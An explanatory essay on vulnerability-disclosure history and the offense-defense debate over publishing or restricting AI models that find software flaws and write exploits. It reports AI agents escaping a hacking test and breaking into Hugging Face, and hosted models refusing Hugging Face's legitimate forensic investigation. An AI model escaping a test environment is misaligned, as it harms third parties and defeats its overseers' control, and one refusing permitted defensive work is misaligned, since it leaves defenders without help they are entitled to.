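# The vulnerability-disclosure debate as a precedent for publishing AI that finds software flaws

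## How software flaws are disclosed, and the argument over publishing them

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the company that wrote a piece of software, the organizations that run it, or the public about its security flaws. Security researchers and software companies have argued since the early 1990s over who should learn of a flaw first and how much detail they should get. The argument now extends to AI models that can find flaws and write attacks that use them, because developers have to decide who may have access to these models.

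A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not permit. Suppose thousands of small firms run the same billing program on their own web servers. A customer opens invoice 1001 and sees that the web address ends in that number. If she changes the number to 1002 and gets another customer's invoice, she has found a vulnerability. The programmer forgot to check who is asking for the invoice. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability. In this case, it could be a ten-line script that requests every invoice in turn and saves the results. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, such as an added line that compares the invoice's owner with the customer who has logged in. The vendor (the company that makes the program) might write that line in an afternoon, but each firm is protected only after it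 installs the patch. If thieves were already running such a script when the mistake became public, the vulnerability would be called a zero-day.

The customer could publish a description of the mistake, which leaves readers to write the script themselves. She could publish the script, which anyone can run. Or she could publish a tool that checks any server for this mistake and hundreds of others, or uses them to break in, without its user having to know about any particular flaw. People have used "full disclosure" to mean all of these, and Heiser (2001), in *Full Disclosure?*, blamed much of the argument on that ambiguity.

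In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) plotted the danger from a single vulnerability against time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw, and it grows as a finder, then a community, then the public learns of it. It jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an easy exploit, because others can copy the exploit for free and run it without its author's skill. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, since many machines go without it. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Both sides of the disclosure debate want to shrink that area, but they disagree about whether secrecy or publicity does so. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, presented their own model of a flaw's life and stressed that the order of events can vary.

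### The case for full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and waited. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) collected these reports and published them only once a fix existed. It was founded in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm overwhelmed much of the internet. According to Schneier, this system gave vendors no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Frustration with the system led to full disclosure, the practice of publishing all details of a flaw without waiting for a patch. Its best-known outlet was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993.

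Schneier gave the economic reason in his 2007 blog post *Debating Full Disclosure*. A flaw harms the vendor's customers far more than it harms the vendor, so a vendor treats it "less as a software problem, and more as a PR problem." To get a patch, researchers have to make the publicity worse. He recalled that companies ignored flaws reported privately and dismissed flaws announced without details as theoretical, but began fixing them once researchers published the full details. He had also argued, in his 2001 essay, that demonstration code was the only way for outsiders to verify that a patch worked.

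Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, disputed the assumption behind quiet reporting that the honest finder came first. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), he wrote that exploits often circulate among attackers for months or even years before anyone tells the vendor. Exploits had also surfaced between a private report and the patch, which suggested to him that whatever one person finds, somebody else has found or will find. Rauch thought users were better off knowing about a flaw that has no patch than being exposed without knowing it, because they could at least switch off the affected service.

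Users also base purchases and plans on what they know. Schneier gave the example of Niels Ferguson, a researcher who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the flaw theoretical. Prospective buyers had no evidence to help them decide whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

Rauch claimed that open discussion had cut new exploits for buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold, from about ten a week to a trickle. But less than two years later, the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overrun in Microsoft's web server. Rauch was more careful about the harms of full disclosure. He granted that it puts dangerous code into irresponsible hands, and said the difficult question was how much harm a flaw would have done had nobody published it.

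### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles flaws in the company's products, during a year of destructive worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) named five of them: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. All five exploited vulnerabilities for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and exploit code. Culp used "information anarchy" to mean publishing such instructions without regard for how they would be used. He accepted that software would always have vulnerabilities, and saw this as a reason to handle them with more care.

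He then disputed the supposed benefits of full disclosure. Administrators, he wrote, do not need to know how an attack works, because the remedy is nearly always a patch or a change of settings, and a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that publicity did not frighten users into protecting themselves. Vendors had released patches for the flaws behind these worms, in some cases a year ahead, but few people had installed them. He warned that pressure on vendors could backfire, because if talking openly about flaws always leads to attacks, vendors "will have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers."

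Culp recommended that a finder tell the vendor, help while it prepares the patch, and then publish which products the flaw affects, what an attacker could do with it and how to protect those products, but leave out step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaw. He conceded that clever people would still write worms, and claimed only that the security community could stop making it easy for novices.

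### How well the two arguments hold

Culp's evidence proves copying, but not that the worms would never have appeared otherwise. His claim about novices does not depend on that, and Schneier largely accepted the claim, agreeing that handing out easy-to-use exploits is irresponsible and possibly criminal. The year-old patches are a bigger problem for both men's arguments. They support Culp's point that publicity had failed to get users to act, but they also show that vendors had already released fixes, as full disclosure was meant to make them do. The worms did their damage in the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and a user's installing it. Keeping quiet about a flaw during that time offers limited protection against skilled attackers. Google Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that hunts for flaws in widely used software, reports that attackers study patches and quickly work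 out what they repair.

The aspirin comparison fits an administrator who has one patch to install and can trust it. Schneier's administrators had too many patches, many of them sloppy, and had to choose among them. Tim Willis of Project Zero later wrote that without technical details, defenders find it harder to decide which patches to install first, test whether they work and write rules that detect an attack, among other things (Willis, 2021). These difficulties matter, though an organization with no security staff would hardly notice them.

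But the argument that attackers may already know about a flaw is weaker than it sounds. A flaw known to ten attackers is less dangerous than one known to ten thousand, as Schneier's own graph implies. Neither Rauch nor Schneier had the figures the argument needs, which are how often attackers know about a flaw before it becomes public and how many of them do. Marcus Ranum, a critic of full disclosure, told the Black Hat security conference in 2000 that researchers were digging up many flaws in order to disclose them. If so, attackers might never have known about those flaws otherwise. Heiser complained that neither side had done the research to settle the matter. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a framework in which one of the main factors is whether someone would have obtained the knowledge anyway.

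The claim that vendors act only under pressure has better support, but it justifies something short of full disclosure, because a finder can apply that pressure by setting a date for publication. Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then publish as promised. In the 2007 essay, he replied to people like Culp that such notice works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat", because vendors would go back to ignoring reports if researchers could not publish.

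Later experience suggests he was right about the need for a threat but too optimistic about how vague it could be. Before Google Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Full disclosure was common for much of that time, so every vendor knew that somebody might publish, but the team says that many fixes took over six months and some never came. After the team attached a fixed deadline to each report, vendors fixed 95.5 percent of its findings in time, counting up to July 2025, and one vendor responded 40 percent faster. The team is judging its own policy, and it acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without deadlines, but fixed deadlines still seem to have worked better than a general fear of exposure.

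### Deadlines as the compromise

Coordinated disclosure, formerly called "responsible disclosure," means telling the vendor privately first and publishing once a patch is available or a deadline passes. CERT/CC, previously known for private reporting, adopted a deadline in October 2000. Under the new policy, CERT/CC (2000) would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, but sooner if attackers were already using the flaw and later if the fix required changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It considered 45 days tough for a large organization and saw no benefit in a shorter deadline. It also refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they harm far more people than they help. In ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000), a CERT/CC team leader said the industry was "moving away from polar extremes."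 The center's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and in 2015 it added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to ship a fix. It twice changed when it published details of flaws that were fixed early. Willis (2020) announced that Project Zero would wait until day 90 however early the fix came, to encourage vendors to finish patches sooner and so give users more time to install them. Vendors did not speed up much, and they kept objecting that details appeared before most users had the patch. In 2021 the team therefore adopted a policy known as "90+30," which gave users 30 days after a fix to install it before the details came out. Leaving aside grace periods and exceptions, the rules are as follows.

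| Rule | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 85 | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, from 2000 | details on day 45 | day 45 | day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2020 | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| Project Zero, 2021 | day 50 | day 115 | day 90 |

The 2021 rule gives users 30 days to install a patch whether the vendor finishes early or late. This helps users whose vendor finishes late, who would have had five days under the 2020 rule, but it removes the reward for finishing early. Willis called the change "a slight regression" for rapid publication and expected to shorten the windows soon, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022.

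That did not happen. The next change, in 2025, addressed a different delay, the "upstream patch gap" (Willis, 2025), when the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that use the component in their products have not passed it on. To alert those companies, Project Zero began to announce each report within a week of making it, without technical details. The 90+30 terms lasted until November 2026, when *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced shorter windows for Project Zero. The AI company Anthropic shortened its own windows the same month.

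A deadline means that finders sometimes publish flaws nobody has fixed. Google Project Zero had done so 95 times by July 2025. It argues that this barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one flaw in a chain, and anyone able to build the rest of the chain could find another flaw to complete it. That argument would weaken if turning a report into an attack became easy.

### Publishing the tools: SATAN and Metasploit

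Culp also approved of tools that help administrators check their systems, provided the tools do no damage and only a legitimate administrator can use them. If a tool's use can't be limited in that way, he thought it better not to build it than to release it and see it misused. Two well-known tools do not meet his conditions.

Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, for free on April 5, 1995. A user typed the name of a machine or a whole network, chose a light, normal or heavy scan, and read the results in a web browser. *What SATAN Is* (1995) says the program reported problems without exploiting them and explained how to repair each one. But users could scan other people's machines as easily as their own.

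The press expected a disaster. *Quotes about SATAN*, compiled by SATAN's developers, quotes the Oakland Tribune as comparing the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses" and the Los Angeles Times as comparing it to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. Farmer had just become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he recalled that he left the company after a vice president and some lawyers told him, shortly before the release, that he could limit SATAN to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, drop it, or leave.

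Venema and Farmer had taken some care over SATAN's release. Under a schedule preserved in a mailing-list post titled *Summary*, selected expert sites would get the program in February and major sites in March, along with public documentation, before the general release. Venema and Farmer called SATAN "a two-edged sword," but said that it looked only for well-known problems and that intruders already had stronger tools. The two also had stronger tools of their own, which they did not release. Fisher (1995), at the US Department of Energy, noted in *A Look at SATAN* that a cruder public scanner had existed for several years, and judged that each system's safety would depend on who ran SATAN against it first. He also pointed out that a few of the weaknesses had no satisfactory fix yet. His team wrote Courtney, a program that warned administrators when someone was scanning their systems.

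No wave of break-ins came to light. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the alarm on Bugtraq and noted that the program needed more memory than many machines had. But Klaus had written the older scanner and sold a commercial version, and two days was little time for attacks to appear. In 2014 Farmer still said that the internet had survived. The evidence is thin, because nobody seems to have counted attacks before and after the release. By 2001 Schneier treated scanners of this kind as ordinary products for administrators.

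The benefit to defenders is no better documented, and one result counts against it. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 2,200 systems, mostly prominent and commercial websites, and described the results in *Shall We Dust Moscow?* as startling and depressing. Garfinkel (1996) reported in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that SATAN had found nearly a third of popular sites highly vulnerable. The owners of those sites had been free to run the same program for a year and a half.

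Metasploit, a free framework, went further by breaking into systems. A user picks an exploit, chooses what it should do on the victim's machine and launches it with one command. Version 1.0 came out on October 6, 2003, with 11 exploits, and the collection passed 1,000 in 2012, according to *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), by Rapid7, which owns Metasploit. The obvious fear was that it would help "script kiddies," people with no skill who run other people's attacks.

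In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) looked for such attacks in almost four years of records from honeypots, decoy machines that log whatever attacks them, at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploits against one of their own decoys to learn what traces each left, and found about 19,000 groups of similar-looking attacks in the records. Many of those had other causes, so they kept only the 700 groups that peaked within five days of the exploit's release. Attacks in these groups peaked one day after release and had mostly stopped a day or two later.

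If novices had been hearing of new exploits by word of mouth, attacks should have declined more slowly. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier inferred that a small number of organized attackers were watching for releases and trying each new exploit across the internet at once. Their method favors that result because it discards groups that peaked later, when novices might have caught up. But a filter without this requirement added only 80 groups, which showed a similar burst. The study recorded few attacks, and simple decoys mostly catch wide scans, so it cannot show how many real machines were compromised.

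These records partly support both sides of the older argument. Some exploits were in use a few days before Metasploit published them, as Rauch would have predicted, but the jump the day after publication came from attackers who had apparently been waiting for the release. Culp's rule would have prevented that jump, but it would also have denied some defenders the tool. Two commercial products with similar capabilities, Core Impact and Canvas, already existed, so without Metasploit only the attackers and defenders who could pay would have had those capabilities.

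## Shevlane and Dafoe's test of whether publication helps attackers or defenders

AI researchers took up these arguments in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It held back the larger versions' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure."

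Supporters of openness also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team published the code for building it and released the largest model's weights to everyone several months later. It took its reasons from the software debate: attackers could easily build their own model, defenders need to know the attack, and secrecy does not work. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later said they were dangerous and gave this as a reason to publish his own team's model in full.

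Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions as well as vocabulary from computer security. Disclosure often makes software safer, but this depends on facts about software that may not hold for other kinds of knowledge. They therefore listed the factors that determine the offense-defense balance of a piece of knowledge, meaning how much it helps attackers compared with defenders.

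### The factors

The harm from a publication depends on counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. It also depends on their capacity to absorb and apply what they read. They have to come across the publication, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires, which can range from very little to expensive equipment and years of training. Even defensive knowledge can help attackers, since a description of a detection system shows them how to evade it.

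Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers of moderate ability, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." A professional thief might find the invoice flaw in the billing program without help, and a thief who cannot program could do little with a description of it. The description helps someone who can write the script but would not have thought to look for the flaw. Publishing the script extends the zone down to people with no skill. The zone can also extend up to very capable attackers, who gain from reading about a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made.

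The same two factors apply to defenders. When a publication mainly warns of a danger, it matters whether defenders already knew of it. A warning is valuable if it reveals one hidden flaw among thousands, but not if it describes a misuse that everyone can foresee. Three more factors apply only to defenders: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The owner of a website can protect all its users by changing the site's code, while other solutions require millions of people to act.

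Shevlane and Dafoe gave the factors no weights and left measuring them to others, so the framework does not produce a score. They considered only deliberate misuse, though an appendix suggests extending the method to accidents. They also left out the non-security benefits of publication, such as economic growth, scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A publication that helps attackers more than defenders could therefore still be worthwhile.

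### Why software may be a special case

Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it easily. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this a reasonable case for disclosure, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Their account of patch delivery does not fit the worms of 2001, which spread after patches had been released but before everyone had installed them.

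Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. For pathogens, there may be no remedy at all. Research that explains how to make a virus helps defenders mainly if it leads to a vaccine or treatment, and for some viruses, such as HIV, scientists had found no vaccine.

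Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed AI research closer to these cases than to software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it. Software that detects AI output offers some protection, but attackers can adapt to it. When the Grover team removed the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Checking telephone calls for artificial voices might also mean monitoring everyone's conversations. And the defenders, often large technology companies with their own AI researchers, were in some cases the most likely to make the discovery without help. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expected publication to do more harm than good to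 security "in a significant fraction of cases," and more often than with software flaws.

They also advised researchers to judge a whole line of research, not only the paper in hand. Some critics had said that GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its output was hard to steer, but Grover and Salesforce's model soon let users steer the text, for example by supplying a headline. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), researchers who build AI agents that break into systems often make the same kind of excuse, saying that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks. That may be true of each prototype, but it doesn't mean that the agents others build from it will also be too weak.

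### Whether it matters that someone else will publish

Shevlane and Dafoe's test takes into account that attackers might discover something on their own, but not that other researchers might soon publish it, which is a common defense of risky publications. They told researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and all would prefer that nobody publish it. Each can argue that the other nine will probably publish, so its own paper will change nothing, and all ten end up publishing. Asking what the whole field should do prevents this, because each laboratory then has to choose as if for all ten.

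The GPT-2 episode shows how circular it can become to excuse publication on the grounds that someone else would have published anyway. After OpenAI withheld the model, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt it and published their version to show that an attacker could do the same and that withholding it was futile. Someone could cite their version as proof that GPT-2 would have come out regardless. But the students were responding to OpenAI's decision, so a field that accepted such decisions might not have produced their version.

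The rule is weaker when some developers will not follow it. If nine laboratories withhold a model and the tenth publishes an equivalent six months later, the nine have delayed access by six months. The value of that delay depends on who has to wait and what they would have done with the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In it, each group obtains a substitute for the withheld model at some rate λ per year, through theft, its own development or a competitor's release. Publishing the model adds q × e^(−λt) to what the group is expected to have after t years, where q is the model's usefulness and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute.

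Commey used illustrative rates, not estimated from data, of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, publication would then have added 39 percent of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50 percent for the defenders, so withholding it would have hurt the defenders more. Attackers with few resources may have no substitute, so publication would give them nearly the full benefit. Commey found that the best release policy depended on the assumptions.

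The assumption about low-resource attackers fits cases where substitutes come from theft or private development. When a competitor releases a model publicly, these attackers can get it too, though some may lack the hardware to run it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer that keeps a model closed can expect to delay most attackers by only months.

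Shevlane and Dafoe's rule therefore needs an exception. A developer should count a rival's release only if it would happen even if developers like itself held back. The exception is easy to abuse, since a company eager to publish will readily believe that its rivals will not wait. A developer that is unsure can still publish later if it waits unnecessarily, losing some months of benefit, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

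### A flaw report, an exploit and a model compared

Suppose the vendor of the billing program has released a patch for the invoice flaw. A researcher could publish a description of the flaw, the script that downloads every invoice, or an AI model that finds flaws in many programs and writes exploits for them. The scores in the table are rough judgments, where "defense" means a factor favors publishing and "offense" means it counts against publishing.

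| Factor | Report of the patched flaw | Exploit script | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Defense: skilled ones can study the patch | Mixed: skilled ones can write it, novices cannot | Mixed: rich groups may have one, novices must wait for another release |
| Can attackers use it? | Mixed: only if they can write a script | Offense: anyone can run it | Offense: the model supplies much of the skill |
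| Would defenders have it anyway? | Defense: customers would not know the danger | Mixed: the vendor has its own test, customers do not | Mixed: large vendors have similar models, small ones may not |
| Can defenders use it? | Defense: they know why to install the patch | Mixed: those with security staff can test the patch | Mixed: someone must check and fix what it finds |
| Will more people work on solutions? | Neutral: the patch exists | Neutral: the patch exists | Defense: many more people can search |
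| Does a solution exist? | Defense: one patch | Defense: the same patch | Mixed: a patch for each flaw, none for the model |
| Is the solution cheap to spread? | Mixed: each firm must install it | Offense: novices can attack firms that are slow | Offense: firms face a long series of patches |

The report probably helps defenders on balance. The script probably helps attackers until most firms have installed the patch, and does little for either side after that. The model is much harder to judge. Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism about AI does not apply, because the model attacks software, which they considered the easiest thing to patch. Their reason for optimism about software does not fully apply either, because it concerned knowledge of a single flaw. That knowledge loses its value to attackers as the patch spreads, but a model remains useful to them because it can look for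 other flaws.

Defenders can use the same model to repair flaws, but it may not be equally good at attack and repair. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five software environments that had never been public, so that the models could not have seen the answers. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. After a repair had stopped the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 later tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers can use whatever works, but defenders in critical sectors need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there is no standard way to check.

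### Two models of tools that help both sides

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the security researcher Ross Anderson (2002) asked whether making flaws easier to find favors either attackers or defenders. He was writing about access to source code, the human-readable form of a program, but the mathematics applies equally to a tool that searches for flaws.

Testers find the obvious flaws first and take longer and longer to find the rest. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is about K/t, where K depends on the original quality of the code. If a tool makes everyone's searching λ times faster and defenders use it for all their testing, their t hours are equivalent to λt ordinary hours, and the chance of finding a flaw in the next ordinary hour falls to K/(λt). But attackers also have the tool, so they can do λ ordinary hours of searching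 in one hour. Their chance of finding a flaw in that hour is λ × K/(λt), or K/t, the same as before, so the tool has helped both sides equally.

Some readers took this to mean that open software is never more secure than closed software. In a 2005 follow-up, Anderson added to the title "that is, in an ideal world." The result holds only if defenders have done all their testing with the tool, which cannot be true on the day it comes out. Suppose the tool makes searching ten times faster and defenders have already tested for 1,000 hours without it. That work is equivalent to only 100 hours of testing with the tool, so an attacker who starts using it immediately has a chance of K/100 per hour, ten times the old figure. Defenders would need another 900 hours with the tool to bring the chance back to K/1,000. This is an argument for giving defenders such a tool first.

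The derivation also assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, but Anderson knew of a vendor that spent a nine-month grace period arguing over which department was to blame. His most serious exception concerns programs with many rare flaws. If a program has a million flaws and each would take a billion hours to find, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, with only about a 0.1 percent chance that the one the attacker will use is among them.

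Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) also made the supply of flaws central to their model in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They supposed that a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. On average, the attacker then holds A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard, the numbers are as follows.

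| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each has found half, further searching helps the defender, because fewer and fewer flaws are known only to the attacker. In Anderson's program with a million rare flaws, both sides would remain in the early stage for a very long time, having found only a small share of the flaws.

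Garfinkel and Dafoe applied this to automated searching and judged its short-term effect ambiguous. Better tools amount to more searching, which could favor attackers for a while. Defenders benefit sooner if the tools tend to find the same flaws for attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win in the long run if defenders could find most of their flaws faster than programmers added new ones. Their model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender knows of it, which leaves out the work of writing a patch and getting users to install it.

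*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the work of fixing a flaw after it is found. In its model, an attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for every user to install it. AI speeds up every step except that wait. When both sides moved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender was hardly better off. When only the defender had the newer model and the attacker stayed one generation behind, the frequency fell to 0.26. These figures depend on success rates estimated by a language model playing a panel of five experts, so the direction of the changes is more credible than the exact numbers. The model also leaves out competition between laboratories, which could shorten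 the defenders' head start.

### Structured access

A head start is possible only if a developer can let some people use a model without giving it to everyone. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers had focused too much on which information to publish. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool that they can use over the internet while the developer keeps the file on its own servers. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2.

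According to Shevlane, publishing part of the information does not work well for technology with both good and bad uses, because users end up either unable to use it at all or able to use it for any purpose. For example, researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate any. Users could do nothing with it unless they found replacement code online, which let them use it without restriction. He put the staged release of GPT-2 in the same category, because the smaller versions were less dangerous mainly as a result of being worse at everything.

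With structured access, the developer can check who users are, limit how much they do, watch for misuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. It also has to stop users from copying the model or retraining it to remove the restrictions. These controls come close to meeting Culp's condition that only legitimate administrators could use a security tool. SATAN's creators could not enforce that condition. A developer that runs the tool itself can try to enforce it, but a request to search a program for flaws may look the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or a thief.

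One objection to structured access is that it lets AI companies decide who may use an important technology, and they have a commercial interest in that decision. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He added that open release does not share out power over the technology, since it lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. His reply answers the objection only if such bodies exist and companies obey them. It also does little for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program if the company rejects their application. A developer can restrict only its own model, so the attackers it turns away may download a comparable one from somebody else.

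## Open release or restricted access for AI that finds flaws

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write complete exploits for them with little or no human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, a program for defensive use. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities, and then let anyone download it.

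### Anthropic's case for a head start

Under Project Glasswing, a form of structured access, Anthropic decides which organizations may use the model. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use so that partners could search for flaws in their own programs and the open-source code they depend on.

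Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected other models to acquire this ability and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in that time. The plan resembles coordinated disclosure, except that Anthropic could not choose when the head start would end, as a finder can choose when a vendor's private time runs out, because it would last only until somebody published a comparable model.

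OpenAI also makes organizations register before they can use its most capable models for this work. In August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape," as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Both companies sell access to closed models and would profit if customers came to distrust open ones. They may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to prefer outside measurements to theirs.

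### The case for open models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had doubts about open release at first. In the Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called an open model at Mythos's level a "more nuanced" case than those behind earlier alarms about open models, which had concerned more hypothetical dangers. By early October he was more confident, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

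Lambert (2026) partly reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on October 30, after a wave of serious disclosures and reported attacks. He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it." He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. He saw only "a fine line" between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure going down. But he still thought open models "are providing balance" between attackers and defenders.

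GLM-5.3's quiet first month is weak evidence for Lambert's claim about April. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no record with its developer, so investigators would struggle to connect an attack to GLM-5.3. The software had also changed, because Glasswing's partners had been searching it for flaws for nearly five months before the weights came out. If that head start worked, it would help explain why so little happened. Both Lambert and Anthropic would therefore have predicted a quiet month.

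The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued more broadly for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He said that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He also said that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, so defenders have more to gain from new tools. He wanted closed models to be widely available, with monitoring for abuse, and he wanted American companies to release more open models.

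Checking software before release is the best of these advantages, because defenders can spend many hours looking for flaws before an attacker sees the program. Outnumbering attackers helps less, because an attacker needs only one organization that has not fixed its software, and defenders elsewhere cannot fix it.

Others think restriction is futile. A June 2026 column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for everyone having a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer.

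### When a hosted model refuses a defender

Restricted access can also hinder the defenders it is meant to help. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face reported that models hosted by other companies refused to help it investigate the break-in, so it used an open-weight model instead.

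Forensic investigators reconstruct an intrusion from logs and from code the intruder left behind. They may have to ask a model what a piece of attack code does. An attacker might ask the same question, so a hosted model's safeguards may block both. Running an open-weight model locally avoids those safeguards and keeps evidence such as passwords and customer records inside the company.

Developers could address this case without publishing weights by approving incident responders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But most companies do not know they will need approval until someone has broken in, and by then they have no time to apply. Hugging Face is also an interested party, since its business depends on open models. Its experience shows that defenders need some model that will not refuse them, but not that every model should be open.

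### DARPA's release of tools that also repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to shape flaw-finding tools so that publishing them would favor defenders. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. The scoring rewarded patches more than discoveries. At the final in August 2025, the seven finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The finalists agreed to publish their systems as open source.

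SATAN included instructions for fixing a problem, but users had to do the work. The finalists' systems write the patch themselves, which removes one reason a project with few programmers might ignore a warning. An attacker can still use these systems to find flaws without patching them. In 2025 that risk was limited because the systems relied mainly on commercial language models, whose developers could monitor their use. An attacker with the published code still needed a capable model, and open-weight models have since made one easier to get.

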